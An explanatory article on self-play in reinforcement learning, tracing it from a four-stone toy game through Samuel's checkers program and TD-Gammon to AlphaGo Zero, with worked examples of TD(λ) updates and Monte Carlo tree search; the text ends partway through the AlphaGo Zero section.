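# Self-play from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero, and whether it transfers to open-ended domains

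## What self-play is and what it needs

Self-play trains a computer system by having it compete with itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The learner may begin with random moves. It learns only from games in which it plays every side, so it doesn't need a stronger teacher or a library of expert games. Programs trained with this method, or close variants of it, have matched or surpassed the best human players at backgammon, Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess).

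Researchers have since tried to apply self-play to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The larger question is whether a method that suits games can also produce capable agents in open-ended domains, such as scientific research or running a company, which have no fixed rules, fixed set of tasks or agreed final score.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Tesauro (1995) describes the basic pattern in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. The learner, or agent, observes a situation, or state, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number indicating how good or bad the action was. It tries to find the actions that lead to the most reward. In a board game, the states are positions, the actions are moves, and the reward is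 the result. Supervised learning, the more common alternative, instead gives the learner the correct answer for every training example.

Two more terms describe what the agent learns. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. A value is the expected final outcome from a given position, and it depends on who plays on from there. For example, a chess ending that a grandmaster always wins is worth much less in a beginner's hands. For a tiny game, a table with one row per position can store both. Larger games need a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (weights), which can give a reasonable estimate even for positions that never came up in training.

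Most board games give a reward only at the end. This delay creates what Tesauro calls the temporal credit assignment problem, in which the learner has to divide credit and blame for a single result among all the moves that led to it. A backgammon game between people usually lasts 50 or 60 moves, and some of the loser's moves are probably excellent.

The agent also needs a simulator to practise in, a program that computes what state follows from any action, with little computation and as often as wanted. Tesauro says researchers like board games partly because a computer can easily reproduce the board, the legal moves and the rules for when a game is over and who has won. Many of these games are also zero-sum, meaning the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever strategies they choose, so with two players, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example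 in game theory, is not zero-sum. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the two prisoners serve 14 years between them if both confess and only 4 if neither does, so they have something to gain together.

The Elo rating, which comes from chess, measures playing strength. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a win counting as one and a draw as a half. With a 200-point gap, the stronger player should score about three points in four games, and with a 400-point gap, about ten in eleven. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. A program that gains hundreds of points over its own earlier versions may still have weaknesses that only an opponent outside that pool would expose.

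### The whole loop on a pile of four stones

A game small enough to work out by hand can illustrate the entire process. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The state is the number of stones left.

Both seats start with the same policy, which is to take one or two stones with equal probability (and to take the last stone when only one remains). Write V(*n*) for the chance that the player about to move, the mover, goes on to win with *n* stones on the table. V(0) is 0, because the opponent has just taken the last stone, and V(1) is 1. From any larger pile the mover hands the opponent a smaller one, and since one side's win is the other's loss, the mover's chance is one minus the opponent's. Averaging over the two possible moves gives

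V(*n*) = 1 − ½ [V(*n*−1) + V(*n*−2)].

For two stones this comes to 1 − ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, for three to 1 − ½(0.5 + 1) = 0.25, and for four to 1 − ½(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.625.

A learning program could get nearly the same numbers without the formula by playing some thousands of random games and recording how often the mover won from each pile. Averaging also takes care of credit assignment here. Suppose the first player takes two stones, the opponent takes one, and the first player takes the last stone and wins. The opening was a blunder because it left a pile that the opponent could have cleared at once, yet the game counts as a win. Over many random games, however, opening with two stones wins half the time and opening with one wins three times in four, which exposes the blunder.

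The program then improves its policy by choosing, in each state, the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest chance of winning. Both sides play the new policy, and the program recalculates the chances.

| Stones left | Mover's chance under random play | Best move by those chances | Mover's chance once both sides play it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | take 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | take 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | take 1 | 0 |
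| 4 | 0.625 | take 1 | 1 |

The last column is perfect play, learned without human instruction. A player who faces three stones must leave one or two, and a competent opponent then takes them and wins. A player who faces four stones can therefore win by leaving three.

With bigger piles, one round may not be enough. At 14 stones, the values from random play differ by only about 0.0002 between the two possible moves, and the wrong move, which leaves 13 stones instead of 12, has the better value. But the new policy is already perfect for every pile up to 13, so evaluating it gives 12 stones a value of 0 and 13 a value of 1, and the second round corrects the mistake.

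### Five parts

The loop has five working parts, and in the stone game all of them cost nothing.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes self-play as ordinary reinforcement learning in which a copy of the agent takes the place of the environment. The opponent is therefore always as strong as the learner. By contrast, suppose a beginner who moves at random plays a perfect player with 31 stones on the table. The beginner starts from a winning position but would have to find the one right move about ten times in a row, and would win fewer than one game in a thousand. Nearly every game would end in a loss whatever the beginner tried, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Two random players, as at the start of self-play, would each win about half their games. As the learner improves, so does its opponent, so the training examples automatically go from easy to hard. Researchers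 call such an ordering a curriculum.

The simulator only had to do subtraction, so it made no errors and could run millions of games with very little computation. The win signal, the information at the end of an attempt that shows whether it succeeded, was an empty table, which left no room for dispute.

Self-play also needs varied situations, which is easier to overlook. Once both players have adopted the improved policy, every game from four stones is the same. The first player takes one, the second takes one, and the first takes the last two. A pile of one stone never comes up again, so if the estimate for that pile had been wrong, no later game would have corrected it. Random moves provided the variety in the first round, but a program that always plays the move it rates highest has to get variety from somewhere else.

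The improvement step turns the current policy into a better one. After recording the results of random games, the players choose the moves with the best recorded results, then play and record again. Recording alone would leave them playing at random. In this game, each round is guaranteed to extend perfect play by at least one stone. If the players handle every pile up to some size perfectly, the values for those piles are exact, so the move chosen from them is also right for the next larger pile. This guarantee needs exact values for every position, which are out of reach in the games that made self-play famous. Plaat puts the number of positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go. Programs for those games have to estimate values with a neural network from a tiny sample of positions, so whether each round still improves play has to be tested by experiment.

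### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made the first well-known attempt at such a loop. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted terms, such as how freely the pieces could move. It used 16 terms at a time from Samuel's list of 38, and it learned by changing the weights and swapping terms in and out. At first he had one program adjust itself while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black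 mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to free it from a dead end.

Credit assignment was a problem for Samuel from the start. His program tended to reward the position just before a spectacular move, when the credit belonged to the earlier, quieter moves that had made it possible. To fix this, he had the program compare scores over a longer stretch of play before it changed any weights.

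The win signal was weaker than in the stone game, because Alpha learned mainly by adjusting its score for a position to match the score it computed a little later, after looking further ahead. Samuel saw that a term that merely counted the squares on the board would always agree with itself without measuring how good the position was. So he set the goal himself by fixing one term, the advantage in pieces, which the program could not change. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

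In a first series of 28 games against Beta, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its human opponents came to describe it as a better-than-average player. After several repairs, it won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 in a second series. Samuel warned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped weights from being passed to Beta in some of the tests. Because Alpha was playing Beta, the scores also show more about the stability of learning than about strength against people. Samuel's later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a greatly improved program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

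### Two senses of transfer

Samuel claimed that the principles his experiments had verified applied to "many other situations". Such a claim can mean two things, which discussions of self-play often fail to distinguish.

Transfer can mean that a trained system keeps its skill when the task changes, or that the training method works again on a new task. The stone game shows how badly the first kind can fail. If a new rule lets players take up to three stones, a pile of four becomes a loss for the player to move and a pile of three becomes a win. The program learned the reverse, so its old table would lose games that a beginner might win. But the same training loop, run from scratch under the new rule, finds perfect play for piles of up to four in a single round. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, is an example of the second kind of transfer. It used one method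 for all three games but trained a separate network for each.

Whether self-play can work in open-ended domains depends on whether the five parts, or workable substitutes, exist there. Samuel had already observed that many economically important problems lack definite, known rules. He chose checkers partly because this kind of learning needs such rules and a definite goal. He thought a program might discover the rules as part of its learning, but that this complication was better left until later.

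Researchers are now taking up that complication with language models. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting its weights to better predict each next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. The resulting base model can write fluently and solve some problems. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers before applying reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, a checking procedure called a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable.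 GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this step, scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem.

This is reinforcement learning but not yet self-play, since people choose the problems and the model has no opponent. It becomes self-play when the model also acts as the opposing player in a game, or as the proposer that sets problems for another copy, the solver. Even then, the starting point differs from that of the stone game, because a model pretrained on human writing begins with a great deal of human knowledge.

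## Learning position values from finished games: TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM replaced Samuel's weighted sum with a neural network and applied it to backgammon instead of checkers. His program, TD-Gammon, learned to evaluate positions from games in which it played both sides, and within a few years it played nearly as well as the best human players.

Backgammon is a race with dice. The players move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 places, called points, and the first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A checker alone on a point is a blot. An opponent who lands on a blot hits it and sends it back to the far end of the track. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. If the loser has not taken off any checkers, the win is a gammon and counts double. During the game either player can offer to double the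 stakes, and an opponent who declines forfeits the current stake.

The dice make it hard to look ahead in backgammon. There are 21 distinct rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn multiplies the possible continuations by several hundred, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A program therefore has to judge positions with little lookahead. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned to do this from recorded expert games, and it won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. He could use it as a baseline for a self-taught network.

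### From a board to a change in the weights

The plainest version of the network received only the raw board, encoded as 196 numbers. Four numbers for each player on each of the 24 points encoded how many checkers stood there, and four more covered checkers that were waiting to re-enter after a hit or had already left the board. These inputs fed a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplied the inputs by its own weights, added up the products and converted the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The output units did the same with the hidden units' results to estimate four probabilities: that White would win an ordinary game, that White would win a gammon, and the same two for Black.

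To choose a move, the program rolled the dice, listed the legal moves and ran the network on the position each would produce. It made the move with the highest expected score for the side to play. The same network moved for both sides from the first game, when its weights were random. Tesauro concedes that learning this way looked unpromising, since two random players can take several hundred or even several thousand moves to finish a game.

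The network learned after every move, by a rule called TD(λ). TD stands for temporal difference, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Richard Sutton developed the rule from Samuel's practice of adjusting an earlier score towards a later one, which is usually better informed. If *Y*(*t*) is an output of the network at position *t*, and *w* stands for its weights, the change in the weights after each move is

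Δ*w* = α [*Y*(*t*+1) − *Y*(*t*)] × Σ λ^(*t*−*k*) ∇*Y*(*k*), summed over *k* = 1, …, *t*.

The bracket is the temporal difference, the amount by which the prediction has just changed. The learning rate α, a small constant, sets how far the weights move. The gradient ∇*Y*(*k*) gives the rate at which the prediction for position *k* changes with each weight, so a small step along it raises that prediction. The sum assigns credit to every position so far. The latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets λ times as much, the one before that λ² times as much, and so on back to the opening.

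After the last move there is no next prediction, so the real result *z* takes its place and the bracket becomes *z* minus the last prediction. This is the only correction that uses information from outside the network, since all the others move one prediction towards another.

As a small example, suppose a table replaces the network, with one entry per position, so that each gradient is 1 for the position's own entry and 0 for the rest. A game passes through three positions, for which the table gives White's chance of winning as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. White then wins, so the outcome is 1. The learning rate is 0.1 and λ is 0.7.

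| Event | Temporal difference | Change to position 1 | Change to position 2 | Change to position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 arises | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | +0.0100 | | |
| Position 3 arises | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | −0.0140 | −0.020 | |
| White wins | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 | +0.0294 | +0.042 | +0.06 |
| Total | | +0.0254 | +0.022 | +0.06 |

The entries end at 0.5254, 0.622 and 0.46. With λ at 1, they would have risen by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06, each a tenth of the way to the outcome. That is close to the method of the stone game, which recorded how often each position led to a win. With λ at 0, the changes would have been +0.01, −0.02 and +0.06. The second position would have lost value in a game that White won, because the next position had a lower estimate. In a dice game this can be the better update, because a single win may be luck, while the estimate for the next position already reflects many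 earlier games.

Correcting the network's estimate for one position also shifts its estimates for similar positions, because it doesn't store a separate value for each. This generalization is necessary in backgammon, which has more than 10^20 positions by Tesauro's estimate.

### What the network learned and what Tesauro added

In the first few thousand games, the raw-board networks learned elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent and not leaving blots exposed. They learned subtler ideas after several tens of thousands of games. The best of these networks, which had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Neurogammon. It did so without the expert games and hand-made input features that Neurogammon used. Those features were quantities that people had judged important, such as the strength of a blockade or the probability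 of being hit.

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network, and the resulting program, TD-Gammon 1.0, was far stronger than either one alone. In late 1991 it played 51 games against three leading players, including the former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel, and lost a net 13 points. Version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games against top players at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon, and version 2.1 lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. The average loss per game fell from about a quarter of a point to a fortieth, while most commercial programs of the time lost well over a point per game to such opponents.

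These samples are small for a dice game. Even if every game were worth one point, luck alone would typically move the total over 40 games by about six points either way, and gammons and doubled stakes widen the spread. The one-point loss could therefore have come from a program somewhat better or somewhat worse than Robertie. Robertie himself rated version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, thought its judgment of positions was far better than his own, though he found technical mistakes in its endgames.

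TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which risks a single checker to try to build a strong point quickly. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out both choices many times with different dice, a method called a rollout. The rollouts favoured a quieter move, splitting the two rearmost checkers. A few top players tried the split in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared. The rollouts are weak evidence by themselves, since TD-Gammon played both sides of the games used to test its own judgment. The tournament results are better evidence, because the opponents were people trying to win.

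Only part of this strength came from self-play. The hand-made features came from human experts. From version 2.0 the program also searched two plies (a ply is one player's turn), so it considered the opponent's possible rolls and replies before it moved. Its training left out the doubling of stakes, which Tesauro added afterwards by feeding the network's estimates into a theoretical formula from the 1970s. Only the raw-board networks, which were intermediate players, learned from nothing but the rules.

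### Tesauro's reasons for its success

Earlier theory and experiments had given little reason to expect even intermediate play from TD-Gammon. Tesauro offers three reasons for its success, and part of each has to do with backgammon.

Tesauro's first puzzle was how the program could choose moves well when its network's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more. Experts often choose between moves that differ by much less. The errors did little harm because the program only had to rank moves. All the candidate moves start from the same position and lead to similar boards, so the network misjudges them by similar amounts. If two moves are worth 0.12 and 0.15 points and the network rates them 0.22 and 0.25, the program still picks the better one.

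The dice also helped the network learn. They led to varied positions, including ones that its own choice of moves would never have reached. Without dice, as in the stone game, self-play can narrow to a few positions and leave a terrible strategy uncorrected. Together with the rule that checkers move only forwards unless hit, the dice guaranteed that even random games would end and give a result to learn from. The dice also made the target smoother, since a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only a little, whereas in chess moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss.

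Finally, the network learned simple things first. The tactics it learned in its early training games were all linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs can express them. Examples are that blots are bad and blocked points are good. These tactics alone made it a better player than a typical human beginner, and they gave it a sound base for learning ideas that depend on context. For instance, holding the seventh point is valuable early in the game, when it blocks the opponent, but becomes a liability once the player's other checkers have gone past it.

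### Hill-climbing and the mediocre stable state

*Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, by Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University, attributes the program's success mostly to the game of backgammon and calls temporal-difference learning "non-essential". To test this, Pollack and Blair removed the sophisticated parts of the training. They kept Tesauro's board encoding, added one input for whether the game had become a pure race, used 20 hidden units, and started all 3,980 weights at zero.

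Their method was hill-climbing, which changes the weights at random and keeps the changes that seem to help. The current network, the champion, played a copy with slightly altered weights, the challenger. They played pairs of games with the same dice and the sides reversed, which cancelled some of the luck. At first the challenger had to win three games out of four, later five of six, and finally seven of eight. When it did, the champion's weights moved only 5% of the way towards the challenger's, because an earlier version that swapped them outright kept replacing good networks with weaker ones that had won by luck.

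They measured progress against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The network lost every game at first but won 40% after 100,000 rounds, and their best network won about 45%. They judged this to be roughly the level of Tesauro's early networks. Only one of ten further runs with the same settings produced a competitive player. All ten did when they waited to raise the number of required wins until challengers were succeeding often enough.

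*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) attributes TD-Gammon's success to co-evolution, meaning training in which the opponent changes along with the learner, and to what it calls the reversibility of backgammon. The networks Pollack and Blair trained against fixed opponents all did worse than a network that played itself. To examine reversibility, they took positions from their network's own games and played each out with 200 sequences of dice. While the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move could still affect the result. In Monopoly, which also has dice, an early lead tends to compound, and a player who has fallen behind can learn little from the rest of the game.

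Pollack and Blair also asked why self-play had so often failed in other games. They treat learning itself as a game between a teacher, who tries to expose mistakes, and a student, who tries to avoid correction. In self-play one program fills both roles, and it may settle into a pattern of play that satisfies both but teaches it nothing. They call this a mediocre stable state. In chess, two copies could steer every game to a safe draw. In a game without draws, they could take turns losing through poor early moves, so that each wins half. The copies don't plan this, but training changes nothing because no challenger does better than the champion, and it can look as if learning has finished. This can happen even though chess is zero-sum, because the process that adjusts the weights is not zero-sum and both copies can escape correction at once.

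A mediocre stable state is a Nash equilibrium of the teaching game, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Pollack and Blair argue that backgammon disrupts such equilibria. It has no draws, the dice keep forcing both copies into new positions, and a few poor early moves don't reliably lose the game, so the two copies can't easily take turns throwing games. This remains a hypothesis, because although hill-climbing did not get stuck in their backgammon experiments, they did not test it on a comparable game without dice.

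### How much the learning rule mattered

Tesauro answered the claim of equal strength by playing his old networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each. *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998) reports that they won 50.7% of games with 10 hidden units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. The 20-unit network is the fair comparison because its design was almost the same as Pollack and Blair's. Tesauro estimates that one percentage point against Pubeval is worth about 35 points on the rating scale of human tournaments. The gap between Pollack and Blair's 40 to 45% and his 55.7% would therefore be some 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

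Tesauro also proposed a cause, suspecting that the hill-climbing networks had learned only the linear part of the game. Pubeval rates positions with weighted sums of the raw board, so a network that can represent more than weighted sums ought to beat it, but these networks could not even match it. He repeated their experiment with a slightly different kind of random noise and got 41% at best. When progress stopped, the weights were still so small that the squashing in the hidden units had almost no effect, and the network behaved like a weighted sum. The small weights are stronger evidence than the losses to Pubeval, because a network could also lose to a linear program if it had learned some non-linear ideas badly.

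Tesauro's figures settle the question of playing strength. Pollack and Blair had never been able to compare their player directly with his, and their 1998 paper acknowledges that his commentary cleared up the comparison. By then they had also softened their claim, granting that temporal-difference learning gave "some advantage". Their experiment is still important because a procedure with no gradient and no way of telling a good move from a bad one within a game went from losing every game to winning two in five against a program trained on expert judgment. Hill-climbing contributed so little itself that much of the early progress must have come from self-play in a forgiving game. Tesauro largely agrees that the game helped, and cites the dice as one reason. Temporal-difference learning appears to account for what was learned beyond the simple ideas, which made the difference between a modest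 player and a strong one.

### Why Go and chess resisted

The same method struggled outside backgammon, which fits the idea that the game itself contributed much to TD-Gammon's success. Tesauro had expected trouble in other games as well as in fields such as finance, which have no simulator to practise in. In Go and chess, the value of a piece depends heavily on the pieces around it, so he guessed that a program that evaluated positions with a weighted sum of the raw board might play worse than a beginner. He also thought that training without dice would need some other source of variety.

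Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, tried a direct copy of Tesauro's approach on the small 9×9 board. Because Go has no dice, they had the program choose moves at random, favoring those it rated higher, and reduced the randomness as training went on. In theory, the network playing White should learn to exploit Black's fixed habits and so keep play from repeating the same patterns, but they did not trust this to happen in practice. The program needed 659,000 games to narrowly surpass Wally, a weak public program.

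They then redesigned the network. It applied the same small set of weights all over the board, treated the two colours alike, and predicted who would own each point at the end, which gives far more information than the final margin. With this design, the self-play network slightly outperformed Wally after 3,000 games. The redesign used human knowledge of Go's symmetries and scoring, but not of its strategy. Training against an outside opponent also helped. A network trained against Wally soon overtook the self-play network, but after about 2,000 games it began to learn Wally's particular weaknesses and got worse against others. They switched its opponent to a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go, and after another 1,000 games it could reliably beat that program at a low playing level. This was a modest success, since Go programs of the time were barely stronger than human beginners.

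Learning chess took still more outside help. Sebastian Thrun's program NeuroChess used 175 hand-made features, because a tiny change on the raw board can make a huge difference in value. Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* also describes a second network, trained on 120,000 expert games to predict the position two half-moves later, that helped identify which features mattered. Training games began with moves from grandmaster play, and the program then finished them by playing itself. NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (about 13%) against GNU-Chess, a public program, when both searched equally deep. It won 11 when it searched two half-moves ahead and GNU-Chess searched four.

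Two of Thrun's difficulties are basic to learning from results. If the network rates every position at zero, its successive predictions all agree, and only the last one in each game gets corrected. Samuel had worried about the same problem in checkers. Thrun's remedy was to make the final result count 20 times as heavily as other corrections. The second difficulty came from training on expert games. NeuroChess tended to bring its queen to the centre within the first few moves, which is usually a mistake. Grandmasters put a queen there only when it is safe, so a central queen goes with winning in their games, and the network treated this association as causal. The habit disappeared when the program played more of its own moves in training, because those games included the consequences. But self-play required a search at every move, which drastically increased training time.

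*Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) describes KnightCap, the chess program that improved fastest. KnightCap mostly avoided self-play and learned from games against people and other programs on an internet chess server. It searched several moves ahead and applied temporal-difference learning to the positions at the end of its best line of play. It began with sensible values for the pieces and a weight of zero for every other feature it could measure. In three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650, an average club level, to 2150, the level of a human master. When it started with every weight equal to the value of a pawn, its rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games.

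Baxter and colleagues then let KnightCap learn from 600 games against itself. In a 100-game match, this version scored 11% against the one that had learned online, a gap of about 360 Elo points. They blame the lack of dice, which left many of the self-play games nearly identical. But TD-Gammon's raw-board network had played more than 300 times as many games, which a slow chess program could not easily match. The result shows that 600 games of self-play taught KnightCap much less than online play did, but not how well it would have played after 200,000.

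Baxter and colleagues add a condition to Tesauro's list, that a program can play the game well without searching far ahead. A backgammon program can compete with people while looking only a move or two ahead, perhaps because people can't look much further themselves. When they took a good backgammon network trained with a one-ply search and trained it for another 50,000 games with a two-ply search, it did not improve. In chess, missing a capture three moves away hurts a player, and looking at the current position alone rarely reveals it. Even at its best, when it often beat International Masters at fast chess, their program KnightCap lost badly to programs that searched faster and deeper, and they doubted that better position values alone could close the gap.

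## Tree search as the teacher: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

KnightCap learned good position values but still lost to chess programs that looked further ahead. DeepMind's Go programs combined learned values with lookahead by using neural networks to steer a search, and the later ones also used the search to train the networks. The first, AlphaGo, started from human games, while AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started from random play.

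### AlphaGo's human start

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can try every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reduced the search with two neural networks in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A value network estimated who was winning, so the search could stop long before the end of the game. A policy network picked out the plausible moves, so the search could mostly skip the rest.

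The policy network first learned to imitate people by training on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict the human player's move. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. It then trained by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, a method called policy-gradient learning made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The resulting network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of games.

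The value network also depended on self-play. When trained on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. Silver and colleagues therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo ran Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many lines of play from the current position and spends more of them on moves that have done well so far or have hardly been tried. AlphaGo judged the position at the end of each line by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a fast but much weaker policy played the game to its end. The network trained to imitate people guided this search better than the stronger network that had gone through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect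 that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5 games to 0. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4 games to 1. According to Plaat, experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

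### What AlphaGo Zero removed

The 2015 version of AlphaGo searched only when it played matches. Its policy network never learned from the moves the search selected, although those were usually better than its own. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues put the search inside the training loop, which let them train without any human games.

They also removed most of AlphaGo's other outside help. AlphaGo Zero received only the current board, the seven previous positions and the colour to play, with no hand-made features. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value, and the search used no rollouts. The search also allowed a player to fill in its own "eyes", the protected gaps that keep a group of stones alive, which every earlier program had ruled out.

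Some human knowledge remained, though none of it was about good play. The program had the exact rules, which it used to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. (MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned a model to use in place of the rules during search.) The designers also matched the network to the grid and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

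### One round of the loop

For a position *s*, the network returns a list **p** of probabilities, one per move, and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and 1 (a certain win). MCTS then looks for something better than **p**. For every move *a* that it could make from *s*, it keeps three numbers. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the prior, the network's own probability for the move. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how many simulations have tried the move, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score:

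*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *k* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The second part of the score is a bonus that is large for moves the network rates highly and shrinks as the search tries them. The sum runs over all legal moves *b*, so it counts every simulation that has passed through the position. The exploration constant *k* sets how much weight untried moves get.

Take a position with two moves and *k* = 1. The search has tried move A nine times and move B never, so the square root is 3.

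| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 3 / 10 = 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 3 / 1 = 1.2 | 1.2 |

The search tries B, although the network gives A a higher prior and A has done slightly better than even. The simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, and the network evaluates it. The search stores the position's priors and passes its value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average. If the new position is worth −0.5 to the player choosing between A and B, B's score drops to about 0.13 while A's is 0.29, so the next simulation goes back to A. B's bonus grows with each visit to A, so the search will try B again later. If A's average stays at 0.1, this takes five more visits to A.

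After 1,600 simulations, the search converts the visit counts into move probabilities, **π**. Each move's probability is proportional to *N*^(1/τ), where *N* is its visit count and τ is the temperature. When τ is 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. Suppose later simulations found a strong follow-up to B that the network had missed, so that B ended with 1,200 visits and A with 400. The network had given A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, but with τ at 1 the search gives A 0.25 and B 0.75.

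The program draws its move from **π**, the same network searches for the other side, and so on until the game ends and the rules decide the winner. For every position, the program stores **π** and the result *z*, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce the loss, a measure of its error:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

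The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player to move won, the term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. It multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. In the example it is 0.81, and its minimum is 0.56, when the network also gives A 0.25 and B 0.75. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant *c*, here 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which would help the network memorise particular games.

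Training moves the value estimate for every position directly toward the game's final result, as in TD(λ) with λ = 1. This result is the only part of the loss that comes from outside the program's own estimates, apart from any finished games that the search reaches. Without it, the network's estimates could match the search's and both could still be wrong, as Samuel had feared in checkers.

### Getting variety without dice

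AlphaGo Zero varied its training games in two ways. For the first 30 moves of each game, it chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, and then it always played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors of the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any legal move. The noise affected only which moves the search examined, and the search could still reject a move that turned out badly in simulation.

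DeepMind also checked that each new network was an improvement. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, both using search, and it began generating the training games only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass by luck only about one time in fifty. These challengers were trained on moves chosen by the search, whereas the challengers to Pollack and Blair's backgammon champion were random variants of it.

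### Three days and forty days

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. The search took about 0.4 seconds per move, so at 150 moves per game, playing the games one at a time would have taken about nine years. DeepMind ran many of them in parallel.

After three hours the program captured stones greedily, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found many standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred some that people had not known. But it was slow to understand ladders, long forced capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn.

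After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

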